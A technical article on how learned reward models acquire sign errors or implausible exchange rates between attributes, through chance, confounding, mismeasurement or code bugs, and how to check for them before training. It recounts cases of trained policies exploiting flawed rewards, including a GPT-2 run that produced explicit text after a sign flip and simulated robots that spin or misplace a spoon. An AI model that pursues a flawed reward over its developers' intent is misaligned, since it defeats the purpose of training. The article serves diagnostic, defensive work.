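# Detecting Sign Errors and Implausible Tradeoffs in Learned Reward Models Before Deployment

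## What reward models learn and the two errors at issue

A reward model is a function, learned from people's choices, that gives an outcome a single score. The outcome may be a chatbot's reply, a stretch of driving or a plan for lockdowns in a pandemic. Developers use reward models when they cannot write a formula for what they want but can tell which of two outcomes is better. They show judges many pairs of outcomes, record the choices and fit a function whose scores agree with those choices as far as possible. They then use the function in place of the judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known use, a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its replies score higher.

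An error in the reward function therefore becomes an error in the trained behaviour. A reward model can count a property in the wrong direction, so that false statements raise a reply's score. It can also get every direction right but the proportions absurdly wrong, so that a dozen false statements lower the score no more than one helpful sentence raises it. These two errors are easy to overlook because developers usually test how well a model predicts the judges' choices, and a model with either error may still predict most of them.

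### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A comparison is a pair of outcomes with a label for the one a judge preferred. People find comparing outcomes easier than scoring them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, but found that two good labellers used the scale differently and that ratings drifted as the texts changed. So they switched to asking which of four texts was best.

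The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which R.A. Bradley and M.E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half; a lead of 2 gives A an 88% chance. To fit the reward, developers minimise a loss, which for a single comparison that A won is

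loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

The loss is about 0.13 if the current reward puts A ahead by 2, and about 2.13 if it puts A behind by 2. Minimising the average loss over all comparisons gives the reward under which the recorded choices were most probable.

These formulas use only the differences between rewards, so a fit can't determine their absolute level. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the fit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't either, because judges compare replies to the same prompt. These constants matter when someone ranks replies to different prompts in one list. In one of their experiments, a model trained without each prompt's average rating ordered replies within a prompt slightly better than the comparison model (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the replies it selected from the whole pool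 had a mean rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

Scale is ambiguous too. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) writes the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature, which describes how erratic the choices are, and shows that multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. The formula above sets the temperature to 1, so a more consistent judge produces larger rewards. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by convention, rescaling their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's texts. This ambiguity is mostly harmless for someone checking a reward model, because shifting the rewards or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change the direction in which a property counts or its size relative to another property, though it does mean that the raw size of a single number tells the checker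 little.

All this assumes that some score function can reproduce the judges' preferences, but often none can. For example, no scores fit a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data and weighted by how often each pair occurs. What a reward model learns therefore depends on which outcomes someone chose to compare, as well as on what the judges value.

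### Named attributes and neural networks

In the simpler of two common forms, the reward is a weighted sum of named attributes. An attribute is a property of an outcome that can affect its value, and its weight is how much the reward changes when the attribute rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The idea is old in statistics. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits A. Springall with a version of that model in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a linear function of measured variables. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives a current example, in which a reward for lockdown rules might count the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of the rules and hospital capacity. Judges compare imagined courses of the pandemic, such as one with few critical cases under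 long, strict rules and one with more cases under looser rules, and the weights are fitted to their answers.

Fitting such a reward usually proceeds in small steps. Each step adds to the weights a multiple of the attribute differences between the preferred and rejected outcomes. The multiple is larger when the current reward assigns a lower probability to the judge's choice. If the preferred reply has two more useful points and one more false statement than the other, that comparison raises the weights on both attributes. Other comparisons have to lower the weight on false statements again, and small or lopsided data may not contain enough of them.

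The size of a weight depends on the units of its attribute. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) fits a separate set of weights to each person's choices in studies of kidney allocation and moral dilemmas. It standardises the attribute differences first, as is common, so each weight refers to one standard deviation of the attribute. Suppose a fit on standardised data gives 0.8 for useful points and −0.6 for false statements, and their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.4 per useful point and −1.2 per false statement, so a false statement counts three times as much as a useful point, even though its standardised weight is smaller in magnitude.

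Reward models for text mostly take the second form. Developers start with a language model, which turns a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers called activations, and add a reward head, a last layer that turns those activations into the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the head is a small linear layer that reads the activations at the reply's last token (a word or a piece of one) and training uses the same loss as above. Multi-head models like the one in *ENCORE* (2025) fall between the two forms. In that model, a network rates a reply on several named safety rules, and a linear layer with fixed weights adds up the ratings.

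A neural reward model has millions or billions of weights in the engineer's sense, but none of them corresponds to "false statements". We can still define the weight on false statements as the change in score when a reply is edited to make one more false statement and nothing else changes. This change is constant in a linear reward, but in a neural one it depends on the prompt and the rest of the reply. An attribute therefore has a range of weights, and their average can hide a group of prompts on which the sign is reversed.

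Some of that variation is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats weights as dependent on context. Accuracy should count for far more than politeness in a question about facts, for example, while a false statement in a short story may do no harm. Sensible variation is hard to tell from accident, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers one way to start, using the comparison data. Its procedure groups replies by topic, measures within each group whether the labels select for or against a given feature of the replies, and keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. A user can then see whether a preference appears in contexts where it makes sense or throughout the data as a spurious correlate. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead examined ten open,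 trained models and found that scores shifted with the framing of the prompt, and that models with similar training differed substantially.

### Sign errors and implausible tradeoffs

A sign error is a reward that rises with an attribute that should lower it, or falls with one that should raise it. The people responsible for the system decide which direction is right, and they may disagree with the labels. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles, it copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Their labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, probably because copied sentences are quick to check. But the researchers thought the human summaries were better. A reward that rises with copying therefore matches the labels but has a sign error by the researchers' standard.

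An exchange rate is the amount of one attribute that offsets one unit of another. In a linear reward, it is the ratio of the two weights, ignoring signs. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, an agent with an environmental rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens of money and delivering one unit of environmental benefit. An implausible tradeoff has the right signs but an exchange rate outside the range that the people responsible would accept. Exchange rates can reveal preferences that direct questions miss. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computed them from the choices of general language models, not reward models, and found morally troubling rates between the lives of people in different countries, even though the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

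An invented example illustrates both errors. Suppose a reward for written replies has two attributes, the number of useful points and the number of false statements. The true weights are +0.4 per useful point and −1.2 per false statement, so one false statement should cancel out three useful points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a judge with exactly these values is far from consistent. The judge picks the better reply 77% of the time when two replies differ only by one false statement, but only 60% of the time when they differ only by one useful point.

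Suppose two teams fit rewards to such a judge's choices. The first team gets +0.5 per useful point and +0.2 per false statement, which is a sign error. The second gets +0.6 and −0.05. These signs are correct, but the tradeoff is implausible because a false statement cancels only one twelfth of a useful point, one thirty-sixth of what it should.

| Reply | Useful points | False statements | True reward | Reward with sign error | Reward with implausible tradeoff |
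|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Careless | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Padded | 4 | 4 | −3.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The true reward ranks the sound reply first and the padded one last. The reward with the sign error reverses this order, and a language model trained on it could increase its reward without limit by making things up. The other faulty reward correctly ranks the sound reply above the careless one, which is equally useful but less true. It fails when the more useful reply is less true. It ranks the padded reply first because that reply's one extra useful point outweighs its four false statements, and would have outweighed eleven.

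Tradeoffs can also be absurd in the other direction. With weights of +0.4 per useful point and −12 per slip, a reply with 29 useful points and one slip scores −0.4, while a blank reply scores 0. Training on that reward would therefore favour blank replies.

The relative weights in a reward matter even when they are set by hand rather than learned. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a language model on a hand-weighted reward, every part of which pointed in a reasonable direction. Rewarding factual precision together with relevance produced answers that beat the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. A version that put much more weight on detail won only 45.7%, even though it made 88% more factual claims than the original model and its precision was 22 points higher.

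Developers normally report a learned reward's held-out accuracy, which is the share of comparisons not used in training on which the reward model agrees with the label. Both faulty rewards above would agree with most of the labels if the judge's choices in the sample mostly depended on useful points.

### A sign flipped in the code

A software bug can also reverse a reward even when the training data is correct. The best-known case occurred in 2019, while Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. For one task, labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. The team fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained GPT-2 to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for diverging from what the original GPT-2 would have written. This is called a KL penalty,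 after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the samples degenerated into repeated words and stray exclamation marks.

Then a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was optimised for negative sentiment while still writing fluent English. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, however cheerful. With the sign reversed, such text earned the highest reward, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. OpenAI's post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019),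 gives the same account and suggests a safeguard modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any labeller stop the training.

A bug of this kind reverses the whole reward. In the invented example, the weights become −0.4 and +1.2, so the highest-scoring reply has no useful points and as many falsehoods as will fit. The exchange rate is still three to one, so a reviewer who looked only at ratios would miss the bug. Held-out accuracy reveals it by falling from 75% to 25%, but only if someone computes accuracy on the number that the training run actually receives. Accuracy computed before the faulty line of code stays at 75%.

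A learned sign error leaves most of the reward intact and the accuracy high. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used more than 52,000 comparisons to fit a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The reward should have fallen as the spoon got farther from the mouth. The model instead learned to use the signed difference in position, which equals the distance when the spoon is in front of the face, where nearly all the recorded attempts took place. Past the mouth, the signed difference keeps decreasing while the distance grows, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the person's head. The model still agreed with 97.6% of the held-out comparisons, and checking the code would not have revealed the error because it was learned.

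## How small or confounded comparison data reverse a weight

In the feeding robot's comparisons, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position nearly always rose and fell together, so even another 52,000 comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Confounding like this can give a weight the wrong sign. So can chance in a small dataset, even one that records every attribute that matters. Someone checking a reward needs to know which problem they have, because more data of the same kind corrects errors due to chance but only makes a biased weight look more certain.

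### Wrong signs by chance

Suppose a team fits a linear reward to n comparisons, having first rescaled each attribute difference to a standard deviation of 1. If the team could collect many datasets of this size, the fitted weight would vary from one to the next. The typical size of that variation is the standard error. For a Bradley-Terry fit it is, at best, about

standard error ≈ 2 / √(n(1 − r²))

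where r is the correlation between this attribute and one other, computed on the differences within pairs.

The 2 in the formula comes from the maximum information a single comparison can provide. A comparison contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first outcome. This product is largest, at 1/4, when the judge is equally likely to choose either outcome. If the judge would pick one outcome 90% of the time, it drops to 0.09 and the standard error grows, so the formula gives a best case.

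The factor 1 − r² is the share of the attribute's variance that the other attribute doesn't predict. At r = 0.95 it is just under a tenth, so 200 comparisons estimate the weight about as precisely as 20 would if the two attributes varied independently. With many attributes, r² becomes the share of this attribute's variance that all the others jointly predict, which can be high even when no pairwise correlation is high.

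If the true weight is 0.3, a lead of one standard deviation on this attribute alone wins 57% of the time. The chance that the fitted weight is negative is then roughly as follows.

| Comparisons | r = 0 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.05% |

*A Perspective on Multicollinearity* points out that a larger sample can make up for any degree of correlation. At r = 0.95, the sample has to be about ten times larger than if the features were uncorrelated.

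The more weights a reward has, the more likely it is that at least one has the wrong sign by chance. If each weight has a 2% risk of a sign error and the errors are independent, the risk of at least one is about 18% with ten weights, 33% with twenty and 55% with forty. Errors on correlated attributes aren't independent. Suppose two attributes correlate at 0.95, both have a true weight of 0.3, and the team has 200 comparisons. An overestimate of one weight then nearly always comes with an underestimate of the other, and in about half of all datasets one of the two signs is wrong. If the second weight should instead be −0.3, the chance of at least one wrong sign falls to about 30%, but most of those cases are worse because both signs are wrong. Useful points and false statements are an example of such a pair, since their weights should have opposite signs and longer replies tend to contain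 more of both.

### Type S errors

Statisticians have a name for a closely related risk. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the Type S error rate (S for sign) as the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign, given that it is statistically significant. At the usual threshold, that means at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true weight is positive and lies D standard errors from zero, then

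Type S error rate = Φ(−1.96 − D) / [Φ(−1.96 − D) + Φ(−1.96 + D)]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The plain chance of a wrong sign, whether or not the estimate is significant, is Φ(−D).

In the worst cell of the table above, where the standard error is 0.45 and D is 0.66, the plain chance of a wrong sign is 25%, but the Type S error rate is only 4%. A team that kept only the significant weights and set the rest to zero would therefore remove most of its sign errors, but it would introduce implausible tradeoffs. At this sample size, only one estimate in ten would pass, and to pass it would have to exceed 0.89 in magnitude, when the true weight is 0.3. The estimates that pass are on average about 3.7 times too large, a factor Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration ratio.

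Their main example shows how large both errors can be. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl, a statistically significant difference. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference about eightfold. If the true difference were 0.1 points, the sign would be wrong 46% of the time.

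Some methodologists think the concept of Type S errors adds little. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size, and finds Type S errors useful mainly for teaching and for discussing studies that fell short of good practice. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, a blog post about that critique, calls the idea incoherent because it only excludes effects of exactly zero, and the resulting probabilities match error rates that statisticians already had. Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* (2026) argues that it is enough to do an ordinary analysis of power, the chance of getting a significant result. In Gelman and Carlin's own figures, sign errors among significant results practically vanish once power reaches 50%.

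In a reply that Lakens added to the post, Gelman stands by the calculations. He says he seldom uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results by significance, and he mentions new work with colleagues that extends the idea to estimates that haven't been selected.

Training uses every weight in a learned reward, whether or not it is statistically significant, so the relevant risk is the chance of a wrong sign across all estimates, not just the significant ones. At 50% power, that chance is still about 2.5% for each weight. The critics' advice to fix a minimum size also works well here. A team can choose the smallest weight whose sign it would mind getting wrong, then collect enough comparisons. Reducing the risk to 1% for a weight of 0.3 takes about 240 comparisons if the attribute is uncorrelated with the others, and about 2,470 if the correlation is 0.95.

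### Attributes left out or badly recorded

Now give the team unlimited comparisons, so that chance plays no part. The true reward is the one from the earlier example, +0.4 per useful point and −1.2 per false statement. Suppose that across the comparisons, each extra false statement comes with four extra useful points on average. If the team records false statements but not useful points, the fitted weight on false statements is

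−1.2 + 0.4 × 4 = +0.4

The judge still dislikes falsehoods just as much, but the reply with one more falsehood usually has four more useful points too, so it wins more often than it loses. The dataset records falsehoods but not useful points, so the fitted weight on falsehoods becomes positive. In general, the fitted weight equals the true weight plus the omitted attribute's weight times the amount of the omitted attribute that accompanies one unit of the recorded one. Here, three useful points offset one falsehood in the judge's true preferences, so the sign flips when more than three accompany each falsehood. With two, the weight would be −0.4, which has the right sign but is only a third of the right size.

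Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, describes a study in which researchers asked a sample of women whether they smoked and followed them up 20 years later. The smokers were more likely than the nonsmokers to be alive. The nonsmokers may have been mostly older, and adding age to the model resolved the puzzle.

Recording an attribute badly is a milder form of leaving it out. A hurried annotator, or a language model doing the annotator's job, will miscount useful points. Let L be the reliability of the counts, meaning the share of their variation that is real, among comparisons with the same difference in false statements. If the miscounts are random, the fitted weights are

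weight on useful points = 0.4L

weight on false statements = −1.2 + 1.6(1 − L)

Random miscounts shrink the weight on useful points from 0.4 to 0.4L. The four useful points that accompany a false statement are worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the judge, but the shrunken weight accounts for only 1.6L of that. The remaining 1.6(1 − L) is added to the weight on false statements.

| Reliability L | Weight on useful points | Weight on false statements | Useful points that offset one false statement |
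|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −1.20 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.88 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | +0.08 | sign error |
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | sign error |

As L decreases, the tradeoff becomes implausible well before the sign flips, which happens below L = 0.25. At L = 0.3, both signs are still right, but only 0.67 useful points are enough to offset a false statement.

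These results are exact for least squares, the standard method for fitting numerical ratings, and approximate for the logistic fits used for comparisons. In a logistic fit, leaving useful points unrecorded also makes the judge look more erratic. This shrinks all the remaining weights towards zero by roughly the same factor, so it has little effect on signs and exchange rates.

L can be as low as 0.3 even when annotation is fairly reliable. Annotators usually report reliability over the whole dataset, where much of the real variation in useful points is shared with false statements and so doesn't help to separate the two. Suppose the counts are 80% reliable by this measure. If useful points and false statements correlate at 0.5, L is 0.75 and the damage is modest. If they correlate at 0.95, L is 0.28 and the weight on false statements is close to reversing, even though the annotation errors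 are the same.

### Whether correlated attributes cause wrong signs

That last calculation bears on a long-running dispute about collinearity, or correlation among the variables in a model. In *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity*, Franses and Heij (2002) argue that correlations among included variables don't cause wrong signs, but correlations between included and omitted variables can, so an analyst who finds a wrong sign should question the model rather than the data. They also reject the common remedy of dropping one of the correlated variables. In the running example, dropping the variable for useful points would reverse the weight from −1.2 to +0.4.

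Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, reaches a similar view by simulation. Vanhove drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations, with a true weight of 0.4 on a variable that correlated at 0.98 with another. The estimates often had the wrong sign, but they averaged 0.4, and their confidence intervals widened by the right amount. Vanhove therefore regards collinearity as a shortage of information rather than a problem to be solved. Kennedy, however, lists collinearity among the causes of wrong signs, because it can spread the estimates widely enough to fall on both sides of zero.

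So far the disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "cause". A team with one dataset gets one estimate, which can be wrong even if the average over 10,000 datasets would have been right.

Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, found 64 recent articles in one journal that reported large, apparently reliable coefficients of opposite sign on correlated variables, and showed that such pairs can be spurious when an unobserved common factor underlies the correlation. Kalnins (2022), in *When does multicollinearity bias coefficients and cause type 1 errors?*, showed that collinearity only widens the standard errors if the model is correct, but amplifies any existing bias if it isn't. Komlos (2019), in *Multicollinearity in the Presence of Errors-in-Variables*, adds that collinearity combined with measurement error can inflate coefficients by more than their standard errors, so that a wrong estimate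 looks well supported.

Kalnins's version seems the right one for reward models, because nobody can record every attribute that a judge responds to, or count the recorded ones without error, so the model is always somewhat wrong. The annotators who were 80% reliable are an example of the amplification.

Kalnins also proposes a check for suspect coefficients. It flags a pair of variables when their correlation is about 0.3 or more in absolute value, their coefficients have opposite signs (or the same sign, if the correlation is negative), and one coefficient has the opposite sign from that variable's simple correlation with the outcome. The check is worth running, but it would flag the correct reward in the running example. Useful points and false statements are positively correlated, their true weights have opposite signs, and false statements correlate positively with winning in the raw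 data although their weight is −1.2. The check identifies weights that depend heavily on the adjustment for another attribute, and sometimes that adjustment is right.

### How much confounding it takes

A team can ask how strong an unrecorded attribute would have to be to reverse a sign, even though it can't measure that attribute's effect. Economists often use Oster's delta for this. It is a ratio that compares two relationships, that of the omitted variables to the variable of interest and that of the recorded variables to it. A delta of 1 means the two are equally strong. Researchers usually report the delta at which the estimated effect would be zero, and treat the result as robust if that delta exceeds 1.

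*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2024) shows that omitted variables can reverse a coefficient's sign much more easily than they can reduce it to zero. One example uses data from a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party. The data are consistent with a negative coefficient once delta, which measures selection on unobserved variables relative to observed ones, reaches 0.586 in magnitude, but with a coefficient of zero only once it reaches 32.

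The coefficient can change sign without passing through zero because delta doesn't determine it uniquely. For a given delta, the coefficient must solve a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions. As delta grows, a negative solution can appear far from zero while the positive one is still there. Masten and Poirier prove that such a reversal is always possible by the time delta reaches 1, the usual cutoff, so no result is robust to a change of sign unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be. Such limits sometimes make a result robust, but they help little in this example because the negative coefficient at a delta of 0.586 is about as large as the original estimate. Across 58 published applications, distinguishing between cancelling and reversing an effect changed the conclusion about robustness in more than half.

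The result concerns linear regression and one way of measuring confounding. In the example with useful points, the weight passes smoothly through zero as more useful points accompany each false statement. Still, when a reviewer hears that only an implausibly strong confounder could explain a weight away, the reviewer should ask how strong a confounder would have to be to reverse it, because a much weaker one may be enough.

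### Other wrong signs that carry over

Kennedy collects 40 examples from economics. Many involve trends over time or the difficulty of separating supply from demand, and have no close counterpart in a set of comparisons. Several others also apply to comparisons, and some of these are not errors in the reward.

The most common false alarm comes from forgetting what the model holds constant. In one of Kennedy's examples, a regression of house prices that includes floor area gives a family room a negative coefficient. With floor area fixed, the coefficient describes adding a family room by taking space from other rooms. Reward weights can be misread in the same way. Suppose a team records the total number of claims in a reply and the number of correct claims, and the judge values a correct claim at +0.4 and a false one at −1.2. The weights should then be +1.6 per correct claim and −1.2 per claim.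 With the number of correct claims fixed, any additional claim must be false, so the negative weight penalizes false claims, although it can look like a penalty on making any claim. Vanhove notes that some combinations of variables can't be held constant while another changes. For example, nobody can change the number of words in a text while keeping both the number of distinct words and the ratio of distinct words to total words the same.

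Interaction terms can also make a weight appear to have the wrong sign. Kennedy describes a model of exam scores in which students' grade average has a negative coefficient. The model also contains the product of grade average and class attendance, and with both terms included, better grades go with better scores for the vast majority of students. Likewise, a reward might have a weight of +0.1 on false statements and a further −1.3 that applies only to factual questions. The total on factual questions is −1.2, which is correctly negative, and +0.1 is the weight only for other prompts, such as requests for stories. If the team leaves out the interaction, it gets a single average weight that depends on how many stories are in the data.

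A few extreme comparisons can give a weight the wrong sign. In data on the American states plus the District of Columbia, infant mortality was higher where there were more doctors per person. Removing the District, which has many doctors and pockets of extreme poverty, resolved the problem. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a comparison's influence on a weight grows with the attribute difference, so one mislabelled pair that differs by 30 false statements has at least as much influence as 30 mislabelled pairs that differ by one. However, Kennedy warns that unusual observations can be the most informative in a dataset, and advises researchers to report results with and without them unless there is an independent reason for removal.

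A more mundane cause of a wrong sign is reversed coding. A consumer confidence index may use low numbers for high confidence, just as a safety rating may use 1 for the safest reply. Kennedy repeats a story about economists who spend a seminar explaining a wrong sign, then find that their software had reversed the outcome variable. If a comparison file lists the rejected reply in the position that the fitting code reads as preferred, every weight is reversed. Unlike the bug in the GPT-2 run, this error doesn't lower held-out accuracy, because the held-out labels come from the same file.

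Kennedy treats a wrong sign as a useful prompt to investigate its cause. He also warns against trying one specification after another until the signs look right. A team that adds and drops attributes this way will end up with a reward that has the expected signs on this dataset, but it will no longer be able to use the dataset to check whether those signs are correct.

### What to compute before fitting

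A team can check for most of these problems before training the reward model it plans to use, as long as it has the comparisons and a value for each attribute of each outcome. For a neural reward model, the team has to annotate a sample of the replies for the attributes that matter most. The check covers only the comparisons, so it cannot detect any biases the model inherits from the language model it starts from.

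The first check is for correlations between attributes, computed on the differences within pairs because the fit uses only those differences. Many software packages report the variance inflation factor, which for two attributes with correlation r is 1/(1 − r²). It is the number of ordinary comparisons needed to give as much information about a weight as one comparison in which the attributes vary independently. At a correlation of 0.95, it is about 10. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2024) shows that collinearity can produce false findings whether the factor is high or low, unless the model is perfectly specified, in which case even factors far above the usual thresholds can be harmless. A factor below a threshold is therefore not enough to rule out a problem, though analysts often treat it that way.

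Counting comparisons is cruder than computing a correlation but often more useful. For each pair of attributes that matter, the team counts the comparisons in which only one attribute differs and those in which the two attributes favor different replies. If only six of 200 comparisons have different numbers of false statements and equal numbers of useful points, those six are worth checking by hand. Under the running example's true weights, the reply with one more false statement should win only 23% of comparisons in which both replies have the same number of useful points, even though it wins more than half the time in the data as a whole. A win rate well above half when useful points are equal suggests reversed coding, bad labels or an unrecorded third attribute.

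When there are few comparisons, adding ones that separate the two attributes reduces the chance of a wrong sign far more than adding more from the old source. In the earlier example, where the attribute's weight is 0.3 and its correlation with the other attribute is 0.95, 200 comparisons leave a 25% chance of a wrong sign. Another 100 comparisons of the same kind lower it to 21%. If the team instead writes 100 pairs that differ by one standard deviation on this attribute and are equal on the other, it falls to 5%.

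In the last computation, a bootstrap, the team randomly draws n comparisons with replacement from its original n. It fits a linear reward to the draw, records the sign of every weight, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the weight on false statements is negative in 700 draws and positive in 300, the data don't reliably determine its sign. Where several comparisons share a prompt or a judge, the team should draw prompts or judges instead, keeping all the comparisons for each one together, or the signs will look more stable than they are.

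The bootstrap measures only chance variation. If useful points were left out of the model, nearly every draw from a few thousand comparisons would give false statements the same wrong sign. It therefore helps to repeat the bootstrap with and without each of the other recorded attributes, and Kalnins advises always presenting both versions. Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, study when adding a variable reverses a coefficient, and look for directions that stay the same however the model changes. Suppose the weight on false statements is consistently +0.4 across draws when useful points are left out and −1.2 when they are included. The sign then depends entirely on how well the team has recorded useful points, and its next comparisons should be pairs in which useful points are equal.

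## What held-out accuracy misses and a trial optimisation shows

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so attributes that are confounded in one set are confounded in the other. Only the few pairs that separate those attributes can reveal an error in how the model weighs them.

### Accuracy on a rare subset

Suppose 2% of the test pairs separate two confounded attributes. A sound model gets 90% of all pairs right. A confounded model gets 90% of the ordinary pairs right but only 10% of the separating ones, so its accuracy is

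0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 10% = 88.4%

With 500 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance. A team would need about 2,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and would also have to know that a sound model scores 90%, which teams usually don't know. On 100 pairs written to separate the attributes, the sound model gets about 90 right and the confounded one about 10. The original 500 already contain around ten such pairs, and anyone who scored them separately would notice that the confounded model gets only about one right.

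Inconsistent judges narrow the gap further. In the running example, the judge picks the more truthful of two equally useful replies only 77% of the time. On such pairs, a perfect reward matches 77% of the labels and a reward with the sign reversed matches 23%, so the gap in overall accuracy shrinks to 1.1 points.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this kind of masking in Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot at work. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Overall it was 0.850. In some failures, however, the robot had opened the wrong drawer, and against those the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is exactly a weighted average:

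overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, here about 0.17. In most of the other failures the robot made little progress, and the model easily separated those from successes. In a second set of attempts, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not (an AUROC of 0.372), yet the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

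### Accurate rewards and failed robots

The feeding robot described earlier comes from the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they generated 324 attempts of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy (a rule for choosing actions). They labelled all 52,326 pairs using a known true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes, and they gave the reward model every input it needed. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

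| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that in all three tasks the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the good one, so the reward itself was wrong. A policy can also fail because the training algorithm didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. This happened in a fourth task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The reward fitted to the largest dataset gave the good policy 816 and the policy trained on it 191, so the reward was roughly right and the training had failed.

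The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the data, attempts with faster joints happened to have slightly higher true rewards, and the model learned a small positive weight on joint speed. This barely reduced its accuracy because the data contained no very fast spinning. The model even correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below attempts that reached the target. Training the arm on this reward then pushed joint speed far beyond anything in the data, until the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward. Removing joint angles and speeds from the model's inputs drastically improved the results. The same change did not help with feeding, where the model misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input that was necessary for the reward.

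More data of the same kind didn't fix any of the three tasks. For the reaching arm, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward went from −13.3 to −11.9 to −42.7. Success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, still far below 99%. When Tien and colleagues simulated inconsistent judges, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. They also collected new comparisons from the policy's own attempts over 50 rounds, but the trained policies still performed poorly.

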